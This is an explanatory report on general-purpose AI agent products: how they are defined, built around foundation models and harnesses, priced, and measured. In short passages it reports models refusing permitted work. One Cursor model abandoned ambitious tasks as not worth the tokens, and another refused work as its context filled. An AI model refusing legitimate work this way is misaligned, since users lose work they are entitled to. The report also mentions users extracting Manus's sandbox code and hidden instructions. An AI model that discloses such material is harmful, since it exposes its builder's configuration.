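# General-purpose AI agent products built on foundation models: capabilities, assessment and governance

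## What an AI agent product is

An AI agent product is software that carries out tasks for people by letting an AI model choose the steps. The user states a goal such as "find me a cheaper internet contract", and the software opens web pages, fills in forms, edits files or sends emails until it reaches the goal or runs into something it cannot handle. Companies sell such agents for programming, research, office work and household errands.

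Every agent product is built around a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve many tasks. This is usually a language model, the kind that also powers chatbots. A language model by itself only produces text, so the product also includes a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, for an action such as running a command or opening a page. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request.

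A chatbot can help someone word a reply to an email. According to the Associated Press account that ABC News ran as *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to answer, and send the reply.

The company that offers an agent often builds it on a model trained by another company, and a third company may configure the agent and deploy it to its own customers. Several organisations then influence each action the agent takes, but none of them fully controls it. This division of control causes much of the difficulty in testing, securing and regulating agents.

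### Four tests

"Agent" is an old word in philosophy, economics and computer science, and it has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses a workable one. It draws four properties from earlier work and includes only products that have all of them.

Autonomy means that the product can work with little oversight and make decisions of some consequence without continuous input. The bar is moderate. User and agent may still plan the work together, which is the second of five autonomy levels that run from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user only observes. Goal complexity means that the product can take a high-level objective and break it into parts; in practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a description that does not spell out the steps. The product must also be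 able to change something outside the conversation, which Staufer and colleagues read as write access to a computer plus the ability to choose among tools. Finally, generality means coping with vague instructions and with new but related tasks. (They use verbs like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, with no suggestion of intentions or awareness.)

Four familiar pieces of software show where these tests bite.

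A chatbot with web search is close to being an agent product, but it lacks write access. Asked to compare heat pumps, it may run half a dozen searches on its own, which is arguably enough for goal complexity. But it only reads information and changes nothing except the text on the user's screen. The Index paper makes a similar distinction between browser agents and the web search in ChatGPT and Claude, which mainly retrieves and summarises.

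A code-completion tool suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. It fails on goal complexity because it has no objective beyond those lines, and on autonomy because a person must approve every decision. GitHub Copilot is harder to classify because it became known for code completion but has since gained agent functions. Staufer and colleagues class it as a coding-only agent and exclude it under a separate rule that admits only general-purpose products.

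Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, meets the Index's criteria. It runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. A user can ask it to find out why a program crashes and fix the fault, and it will read files, edit them, run the program and try again. Anthropic advertises it for coding, but the Index includes it because code can be used for almost any task on a computer, from sorting receipts to analysing a spreadsheet. Command-line agents often ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command. This does not disqualify them, because the autonomy test allows the user to make critical decisions.

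The last case is a fixed script that calls a model once. Suppose a programmer writes a script that sends each new customer complaint to a language model, gets back a one-word label and moves the complaint to the matching folder. The script runs unattended all night, changes files and may even use the same model as Claude Code. It is still not an agent, because the programmer fixed every step in advance. The model only supplies a label and doesn't select tools, and the script can't do any other job. Running unattended is therefore a poor sign of agency. The deciding factor is whether the model's output determines what happens next, which depends on the harness as much as on the model.

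The boundary between agents and other AI products is imprecise. The threshold of three tool calls is a convention and doesn't mark a change in how a product works. Many products also fit both categories. ChatGPT can answer simple questions and act autonomously on websites from the same window, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not foresee which requests will have real-world consequences. Business platforms often run a fixed sequence of steps but let a model choose its own actions at one or two of them. The tests therefore work fairly well for classifying specific modes and configurations, but less well for whole products.

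### Model, system and product

In everyday talk, people use the same names for the model, the system and the product. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its harness. The product is the system as a company offers it, with a name, a price and terms of use.

Dots, the personal assistants that OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in September 2026, show why it helps to distinguish a product from the model inside it, because they kept their name while the model changed. They first ran on GPT-6 Astra. In November, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models that need less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. Later that month it released two more models, one of which, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as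 GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in OpenAI's own evaluation.

The harness can change separately too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces that model, also describes an update to the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, meant to help it operate a computer faster. OpenAI says the new model and harness together make tasks 1.9 times faster, so looking only at the model would miss part of the gain.

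Making a model is very different from making an agent. A model developer begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of data. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task, and tries to align the model, or make it behave as intended. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra drew on years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the training run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Few organisations can afford a training run of that size.

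An agent builder who rents a model needs none of this. The builder pays to use the model and does ordinary software engineering, which involves writing the instructions the model receives with each task, connecting tools, designing an interface, and limiting what the agent may access or spend. The simplest agents take hardly any engineering. Customers of HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, set up agents by filling in a ready-made template.

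Agents can be expensive to run, because an agent may call its model many times for a single task. OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT described the abilities of Dots as "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that the company kept them on its $100-a-month plan until its models became more efficient. Developers also train models with agents in mind. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) presented two new models as built for personal and professional agent tasks. An agent's skill at using tools therefore comes partly from its model's training, even when the agent's builder rents the model.

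### Who makes, configures and uses an agent

The model developer trains the foundation model. The agent builder designs the harness and offers the product. A deployer is an organisation that uses the agent in its own business or service, and the user is whoever gives the agent tasks. The agent also interacts with websites and outside services, whose owners may have no dealings with any of these parties. One company can fill several of these roles, and products differ mainly in who fills each role.

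OpenAI fills two of these roles for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates websites for its user. It trained the model and built the harness. It also hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works, so it can see much of what happens in use. Staufer and colleagues point out that such a company can, in principle, coordinate safety measures from the model to the finished product. Most builders of chat agents cannot do this because they depend on models built by others.

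When Manus launched, its maker had no large language model of its own. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released it in March 2025 as an agent that browses the web and writes reports autonomously, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) recounts. The company built a framework around existing Western models, and its annual revenue passed $100 million within eight months, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). If that figure is right, a good harness on another company's model can be a substantial business. The builder can change its instructions and tools at will, but it depends on the other company's training for the model's behaviour.

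HubSpot's Breeze Agents add a further party. OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot's software picks one automatically. HubSpot provides the platform, the templates and the connections to customer records. The subscribing business decides what its agent is for, which tools it gets and which events trigger it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls, or even sees, what the other has contributed. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customer cannot inspect the model. OpenAI may be a supplier in one market and a competitor in another, because it sells models to agent builders, finished agents to consumers, and a platform on which businesses can build their own agents.

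### Thirty products at the end of 2025

The Index is the best available picture of this market, though its method limits the conclusions it can support. Staufer and colleagues used language-model searches to gather 95 candidates and checked the list against other catalogues and with two experts on the Chinese market. To be included, a product had to pass the four agency tests and meet at least one of three criteria for impact: enough public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer belonging to one of several industry safety or transparency schemes. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and general in purpose. Thirty products met these conditions on 31 December 2025.

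Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information for each of the 30 products, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. They ran no experiments on the agents. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four products. The Index therefore records what large companies disclose about popular products. It excludes small or specialised agents and those that firms build for internal use.

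Twelve of the 30 products are chat applications with tools, such as Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five, including Perplexity's Comet, are browser agents, which mostly work by clicking and typing on web pages or on a device's screen. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, on which businesses assemble agents for their own processes. The boundaries between these groups are also unclear: the AI Agent Index website lists the product Browser Use under enterprise, while the paper discusses it among the browser agents.

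The market was young and concentrated. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 24 first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of the 30, and Chinese companies made five. OpenAI made five, Google three and Anthropic two, together a third of the total. Builders advertised 12 products for research and gathering information, 11 for automating business workflows, and seven for operating websites and screens.

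Concentration is even greater among the underlying models. Staufer and colleagues report that almost all the agents rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This description fits better outside China, because the paper also notes that Chinese developers, who made a sixth of the sample, run their own models. A price rise, an outage or a flaw in one family can therefore affect many products from unrelated companies at once. Nine of the 30 products reduce this risk by letting customers choose among models from different suppliers. Concentration also helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models.

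### Muse, Dots and Manus in 2026

In mid-2026 the website of the AI Agent Index still carried the 2025 edition, so its figures predate the year's two big consumer launches.

Meta released Muse, an AI agent, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's agent has a dedicated virtual computer in the cloud with its own browser, and the agent keeps working after the user closes the app. It checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. At launch, Muse ran on Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Most of what it does is free.

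Within weeks, more than three million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By 21 October, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About a quarter of them, or roughly two and a half million people, used it on any given day, which is a better guide to real use than the ten million. Shopping was the most common activity. More than a quarter of users did it, and the average purchase was over $200. So many people already let an agent spend their money, at least with a confirmation step.

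OpenAI released Dots in response to Muse, three weeks after Muse came out. Each Dot also has a cloud computer and a browser, and at launch it could connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan and to Europe. In one example of intended use from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot might notice, without being asked, that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, look up the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves.

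Both products pass the four tests easily, but neither fits neatly into one of the Index's three categories. People talk to them as they would to a chatbot, they work through a browser, and they can act on events in the background as enterprise agents do. In each case, the same company makes both the model and the agent.

Meta, the company behind Muse, bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. The deal would have combined a company that paid to use other companies' models with one that trains its own. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and by September Manus was again operating independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

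Who owns Manus is less clear. *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported in August that the Chinese technology group Tencent would become the largest shareholder by buying Meta's stake together with two earlier investors, HSG and ZhenFund, for roughly what Meta had paid. Tencent had not commented by then. An unnamed source in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026) expected Tencent to remain an outside investor with a minority of the shares. At the start of September, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) still described the ownership as uncertain.

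## How software around a model turns it into an agent

A language model keeps no memory of a job between calls, so the harness has to supply everything the model needs each time.

### The agent loop

The core of a harness is a short program known as the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one in OpenAI's Codex. Other harnesses differ in detail, but a simplified version looks like this:

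```text
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's task

repeat:
    reply = call_model(context)
    append reply to context

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to user and stop

    call = parse(reply)
    if call makes no sense:        result = error message
    else if permission denied:     result = refusal
    else:                          result = execute(call)

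    append result to context
    if context is too long:        context = compact(context)
```

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to find out why orders from customers named O'Brien fail and to fix the problem. The harness first assembles the context, all the text the model will receive. This includes the builder's instructions, a description of each tool, a few facts about the computer, and, at the end, the owner's request. The harness sends the context to the model, usually over the internet to the model developer's servers. Software there splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models process and that developers charge for.

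The model's first reply is a tool call, a request to search the shop's code for the word "order". The harness parses the call, turning the text into a command that a program can run. If the model has left out a required argument, the harness returns an error message, and the model can often correct the mistake on its next call. The harness then checks whether the action is permitted. A search normally passes at once, but deleting a file may need the owner's approval, depending on the product's settings. The harness then runs the search and adds the result, a list of six files, to the context.

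The model now receives the whole context again, slightly longer than before. Over the next few calls it requests two of the files and a run of the shop's tests. On the eighth call it requests an edit to the code that puts customers' names into database commands, where the apostrophe in O'Brien had been ending the name too early. The tests fail because another file relied on the old behaviour. The harness adds that error to the context, and a later edit fixes it. On the twentieth call the model replies with a short summary of the changes and no tool call, so the harness returns control to the owner.

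This test for completion is crude. Bolin explains that a turn in Codex ends when the model outputs a message for the user instead of a tool call. That message may announce a finished job or ask a question, and the basic loop doesn't check whether O'Brien can now buy anything. A builder can add stricter conditions, such as requiring the tests to pass before the agent stops, or limiting its steps and spending.

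### Instructions, tools and the Model Context Protocol

The instructions in the context come from several parties. Codex has a separate set of base instructions for each model. It adds a message listing the folders the agent may change and when it should ask first, followed by any instructions from the user's own files. Each message has a role that determines its weight, with "system" highest, followed by "developer", "user" and "assistant". Bolin notes that when a harness uses OpenAI's servers, the server controls the content of the system message. The model developer therefore controls the highest-ranked message, even though a builder who rents the model writes most of the context.

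Small changes in the wording of instructions can have large effects. *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models* gives an example from Cursor, a coding agent known as Grok Build since November 2026. Its developers had once instructed the model to preserve tokens and avoid waste. On ambitious tasks, the model sometimes stopped work and output a message that it was not supposed to waste tokens and that the task did not seem worth continuing.

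A tool description consists of a name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and a list of the arguments it needs. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. A coding agent needs few tools, because a shell can start almost any other program on the computer.

Agents usually get tools for outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. To make a service available to agents, such as a weather forecast or a company's customer records, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server. The harness requests the server's list of tools and copies their descriptions into the context. When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the harness forwards it to the server and adds the result to the context. In Bolin's example, a weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude and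 returns a forecast. The model needs no special training to use that tool, and the same server works with any harness that supports MCP.

This convenience lets users connect far more tools than a model handles well. Drawing on his experience as chief scientist at Manus, Ji (2025) writes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that someone will inevitably plug in hundreds of tools, and that the model then more often picks the wrong one or takes an inefficient route. MCP also connects the agent to other organisations' software. Codex confines its own shell tool to a restricted area of the computer, but it does not confine tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

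### Why long tasks cost more than they seem to

Each call sends the whole context again, so the model processes the early parts of the job over and over. Suppose, as a plausible example, that the first context in the O'Brien repair has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, of which the model outputs 300 and the tools return 1,700. The first call then takes in 10,000 tokens and the twentieth takes in 48,000. Over twenty calls, the model processes 580,000 tokens of input, although the record of the job stays under 50,000, and outputs only 6,000. The ratio of input to output is about 97 to 1, close to the average of 100 to 1 that Ji reported for Manus.

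If the first context has B tokens, each step adds d tokens and the job takes n calls, the total input is nB + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. If B is five times d, going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the total input by about 3.4.

Prompt caching removes most of the expense. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse its computation for that part, and the developer charges less for it. Ji wrote that a million input tokens on Claude Sonnet in mid-2025 cost $3 if fresh and $0.30 if cached. At those prices, the example works out as follows.

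| Job | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 calls | 580,000 | $1.74 | $0.30 |
| 40 calls | 1,960,000 | $5.88 | $0.83 |
| 40 calls, compacted once after the 20th | 1,310,000 | $3.93 | $0.67 |

Output tokens add to the cost. In July 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.8 was five times as high for output as for input, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At that ratio, the 6,000 output tokens in the shorter job would add nine cents.

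Bolin writes that caching makes the computation needed to run the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. Caching reduces the bill a little less, because cached tokens are still billed at a low rate, so the longer job in the table costs 2.7 times as much as the shorter one.

Prompt caching works only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Ji warns against putting the exact time at the top of the instructions, because it changes with each prompt and nothing after it can be reused. A bug in Codex once caused similar cache misses by listing MCP tools in an inconsistent order. When a user changes the permissions halfway through a job, Codex now leaves the old message unchanged and appends a new one, which preserves the cache.

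The last row of the table shows compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a short summary. The example assumes that one extra call shrinks 50,000 tokens to 15,000. With caching, this saves only about a fifth of the input cost. The main reason for compaction is to keep the history within the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. Ji notes that a model's performance also tends to decline in long contexts, even when they fit in the window.

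Compaction loses information, and nobody can know which details will matter ten steps later. In Codex, OpenAI's servers return the compacted history with an encrypted item that only they can decode. This item may preserve more than a written summary would, but builders can't read it to check what the agent has retained.

Demanding tasks cost far more than O'Brien's order. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model averaged 110 steps and $10.19 per task at a high effort setting on the company's own programming benchmark. The same table lists 90,268 tokens per task, which would work out to more than $110 per million tokens. That is many times the usual price, so the count probably leaves out the history that the model reprocesses at each step.

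### Files, plans and sub-agents

Storing information in files lets an agent shorten its context without losing anything permanently. Manus could drop the text of a web page from the context as long as it kept the address, or drop a document and keep its location on the disk. If the details became relevant again, the model could request them. Ji describes the file system as unlimited memory that the agent can operate by itself. This works only if the model requests the right file at the right time.

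Plans are often stored as files too. On complex tasks, Manus creates a to-do list and rewrites it after each stage, ticking off what it has finished. A typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls in 2025, which is long enough for a model's output to drift away from the original goal. Ji's explanation is that rewriting the list puts the goal back at the end of the context, where it influences the next output more than it would in the middle. This is plausible, but he offers it as practical experience, without measurements. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan, which also leaves the updated plan in the context.

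A sub-agent is a second loop, with its own empty context, that the main agent starts for part of a job. One might search 200 files for every place where the shop handles a surname and return a single paragraph, so that only the paragraph is added to the main context. The sub-agent can also run on a different model. For Cursor, Heule and Katz recommend this in *Continually improving our agent harness* over switching models mid-conversation, because a switch loses the cache and leaves the new model with a history full of another model's tool calls. But a sub-agent starts with only the information about the job that the main agent passes on, so a vague description can waste the whole effort.

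### Sandboxes and automatic checks

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. It may be a separate virtual computer in the cloud, as with Manus, or a set of limits on the user's own machine. Cursor's sandbox blocks unauthorised access to files and the network, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. A sandbox's limits apply whatever the model outputs, whereas an instruction not to touch certain files only makes the model less likely to request access to them.

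Automatic checks give the model evidence about its own work. For code, these include tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes). When Cursor's team built its first agent in late 2024, the harness reported linter errors after every edit, returned more of a file when the model requested too few lines, and limited the number of tool calls per turn. Heule and Katz say most of these aids are gone because newer models fetch what they need.

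Builders disagree somewhat about whether to leave failures in the context. Ji advises leaving them in, since a model is less likely to repeat a failed action when it receives that action and the error message. Heule and Katz warn that errors left in the context waste tokens and degrade later decisions, which they call "context rot". The two accounts may concern different kinds of error. A failed test contains information about the shop's code, while a tool failure caused by the harness only adds clutter. Neither account includes an experiment that would settle the matter.

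### Manus in 2025: a harness around rented models

Manus, in its early form, is a well-known example of an agent built on models that other companies developed. In March 2025, a user on X asked Manus for the code running in its sandbox and received it. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), the code pointed to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, a free program for operating websites. Ji confirmed the basic design. Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models are open-weight, which means that Alibaba publishes the trained networks for others to run and modify. Manus also did some training itself, fine-tuning its Qwen models for its own purposes.

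The system divided the work among a planner agent, a knowledge agent and an executor agent. Users communicated only with the executor, which had no access to the details of the other agents. Ji said this helped keep contexts short. As a side effect, people who tried to extract the system's hidden instructions usually got invented text, because the executor's context did not contain the real ones.

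Ji chose to rent models partly because of his experience at an earlier start-up, where he had trained language models from scratch and GPT-3 made them irrelevant almost overnight. With a rented model, his team could release an improvement in hours instead of weeks and benefit whenever the suppliers' models got better. This still took a lot of engineering, and by July 2025 the team had rebuilt its framework four times.

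Some of that engineering worked around the behaviour of models that Manus couldn't retrain. When the agent reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, for instance, it tended to repeat the same actions because its context was full of them, so the team slightly varied the wording and format of the entries. The team also wanted to limit which tools the model could use at a given moment, but deleting tool descriptions from the context would have invalidated the cache. Instead, the harness kept all the descriptions and blocked certain tool names while the model was generating its reply. To make this easy, the team began every browser tool's name with "browser" and every command-line tool's name with "shell". Techniques like this work only if the model's supplier offers some way to constrain its output.

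Ji's July 2025 account describes one loop with a to-do file and does not mention the planner or the knowledge agent. The file may have replaced the planner, or Ji may have chosen to write about other things. Both accounts are too old to show which models or structure Manus uses at the end of 2026.

### What comes from training and what comes from the harness

Cursor runs many companies' models in a single product, so its engineers can see which habits come from the model rather than the software around it. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing a patch, a compact list of lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Heule and Katz report that either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one uses more tokens and leads to more mistakes, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on.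 In their experience, Claude models also cope better with imprecise instructions, while OpenAI's follow instructions more literally. One unnamed model began to refuse work as its context filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. The engineers reduced the refusals by changing the instructions, but they could not remove the cause.

Other properties depend on the harness, which determines which tools exist, what the model receives at each step, which commands run and when the loop ends. However it was trained, a model can't edit a file if the harness provides no way to do it, and a dangerous command has no effect if the harness blocks it.

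Many behaviours depend on both the model and the harness. When Cursor added a tool for reading linter errors, OpenAI's Codex models rarely called it when given only its description. They did much better once the instructions spelled out when to call it. These models also output notes on their reasoning between tool calls, and the harness has to send the notes back with each new call to the model. When Cursor left them out in a test, GPT-5-Codex's performance on Cursor's benchmark fell by 30%. OpenAI had found a 3% drop for the ordinary GPT-5, but on a different benchmark, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A user who saw only the finished product could easily blame the model for such a fault in the harness.

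The division of work between the model and the harness also changes over time. Compaction began as a job for the harness, and in early versions of Codex the user had to start it with a command. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) then introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, although the harness still triggers the process.

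### Models trained inside a harness

The distinction between model and harness is harder to maintain for Codex, because OpenAI trains its Codex models with the Codex harness in place. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026), says the models learn during training to use tools, run in loops, compact their context and verify their work. Chua says OpenAI also shapes the harness around how the models plan and recover from failure.

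Builders need to adapt their harness to a model like this. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advises them to start from its standard instructions and to adopt its version of the patch tool, which it says has a large effect on performance. Cursor's engineers renamed their tools to resemble shell commands for an earlier Codex model, because OpenAI had trained it to do most things through the shell. Builders who follow this advice still write their own harness, but the model developer has made some of the design decisions.

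Still, a model trained inside one harness can evidently work in others, though this takes some engineering and may reduce performance. Warp, which also makes a coding agent, reports in *Codex Models Now Available in Warp* that the newer Codex models are much more robust across different harnesses and worked well in its own after some targeted changes.

### Builders that train their own models

Cursor went further than Manus and became a model developer of sorts. For years it had paid to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold competing coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this left it little freedom to set its prices. In 2025 it released Composer, a model it had specialised for software engineering through reinforcement learning, as Willison noted at the time.

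Composer 2, which followed in March 2026, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two stages of further training. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning. The system ran a group of attempts at each programming task, scored them, and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely.

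Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, with tools that closely matched those in Cursor's product, backed by a copy of the product's server software. The training covered several things that other builders handle in the harness. When a job outgrew the context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. Training applied the final score to the summaries as well as the code, which made summaries that lost important details less likely. Cursor's researchers found that training the model to summarise this way produced fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens. They also penalised the model for leaving its own to-do items unfinished. Manus got to-do lists from a model it could not retrain, so a user who sees such a list can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from training.

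Cursor did not make the origin of Composer 2 clear at launch, and some reports treated this as a small scandal. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The evidence therefore supports criticism of Cursor's disclosure, but not a claim that it misused the model.

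It is harder to say how much of Composer is Cursor's own work. A Cursor employee put the base model's share at roughly a quarter of the pre-training. For the later Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the computing power to Cursor's additional training. But computing power measures effort, and a small share of it could still supply most of a model's general knowledge.

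On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work in a terminal, and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing reported software faults. However, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own set-up, which would leave almost no gain. Some of the large improvement on Cursor's benchmark probably reflects a better fit between model and harness, because Cursor draws the benchmark from its engineers' sessions with the product and trained Composer 2 in that same product. The Terminal-Bench result suggests that the model also became more capable in general.

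Cursor is both an agent builder and, in part, a model developer. It could train unwanted behavior out of Composer, which Manus could not do with Claude. It also inherited the results of Moonshot's earlier training, which it did not control. Legal rules have their own criteria for whether such a company also counts as a model provider.

Having a model of its own soon became more valuable to Cursor. SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones in the meantime. OpenAI cited past breaches of contract by Musk's companies and used a clause that allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. According to Ehsan's *The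 Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly extended access with no end date, but SpaceX has not confirmed this. Under the original notice, a builder that depended entirely on OpenAI would have had eleven weeks to move its product to another model.

Cursor's team now trains models with SpaceX's AI division. Together they trained Grok 4.7 on a new base model, partly to work with the harness of another product, Grok Bot. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor kept its agent harness when it was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Users can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, so the same agent can run on its owner's model or a competitor's.

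## What the model can do and what the product can do

How well Grok Build fixes software depends on the model it runs on, so its performance can't be judged without naming that model. Sometimes the harness and the budget matter just as much.

### Three meanings of capability

In the broadest sense, a model's capability is what it could do in the best harness anyone could build for it. Nobody can measure this directly, because someone may always build a better harness, so test results give a lower bound. Researchers adjust the harness to bring out more of a model's ability, a process they call elicitation.

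A test can measure the capability of a model in a given harness, meaning the share of a fixed set of tasks that the two complete together. For a product, the definition should also include cost, because customers want to know how often the agent succeeds at a given price, and perhaps within a given time.

In this invented example, two models attempt the same office tasks in two harnesses. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

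| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60%, $2.00 | 45%, $0.90 |
| Model B | 50%, $0.50 | 55%, $1.50 |

Model A leads by ten percentage points in harness 1, and model B leads by ten in harness 2. Their averages are equal, so the table gives no reason to call either model better. A buyer who can spend a dollar per task can't afford the most successful combination and should choose model B in harness 1. That pairing also costs the least per success, at $1.00, against $3.33 for model A in the same harness. (To get these figures, divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. This assumes that someone can spot a failure cheaply and that a new attempt has the same chance as the last.)

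### One try, any try and every try

The success rate, which papers often label pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Agents' performance varies from run to run, so evaluators also report results over several attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.6 and three attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 22%.

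Both figures describe the same agent. The higher one is relevant to a programmer with a thorough set of tests, who can discard two bad attempts and keep the good one, and the lower one to a shop whose agent handles refunds all day with nobody checking.

Real agents' results vary less between attempts at the same task than these formulas suggest, because some tasks are easy for them and others are out of reach. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks had a 50% chance of success, the agent's overall success rate would also be 50%, but three attempts would yield at least one success on only about 63% of tasks.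 With a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be 88%.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a similar result for office work. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 41% to 48% of single attempts in three professional fields. Over four runs, it solved 246 of the 480 tasks (51%), presumably counting every task it solved at least once. If each attempt at every task had had the same 45% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 91% of the tasks. The extra attempts evidently solved few additional tasks.

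### METR's time horizon

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR's solution is to measure difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in one common form is:

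P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. For GPT-5, METR estimated h at about 2 hours 17 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.6, that agent would have a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 28 minutes.

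The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's human experts start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or a new employee two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

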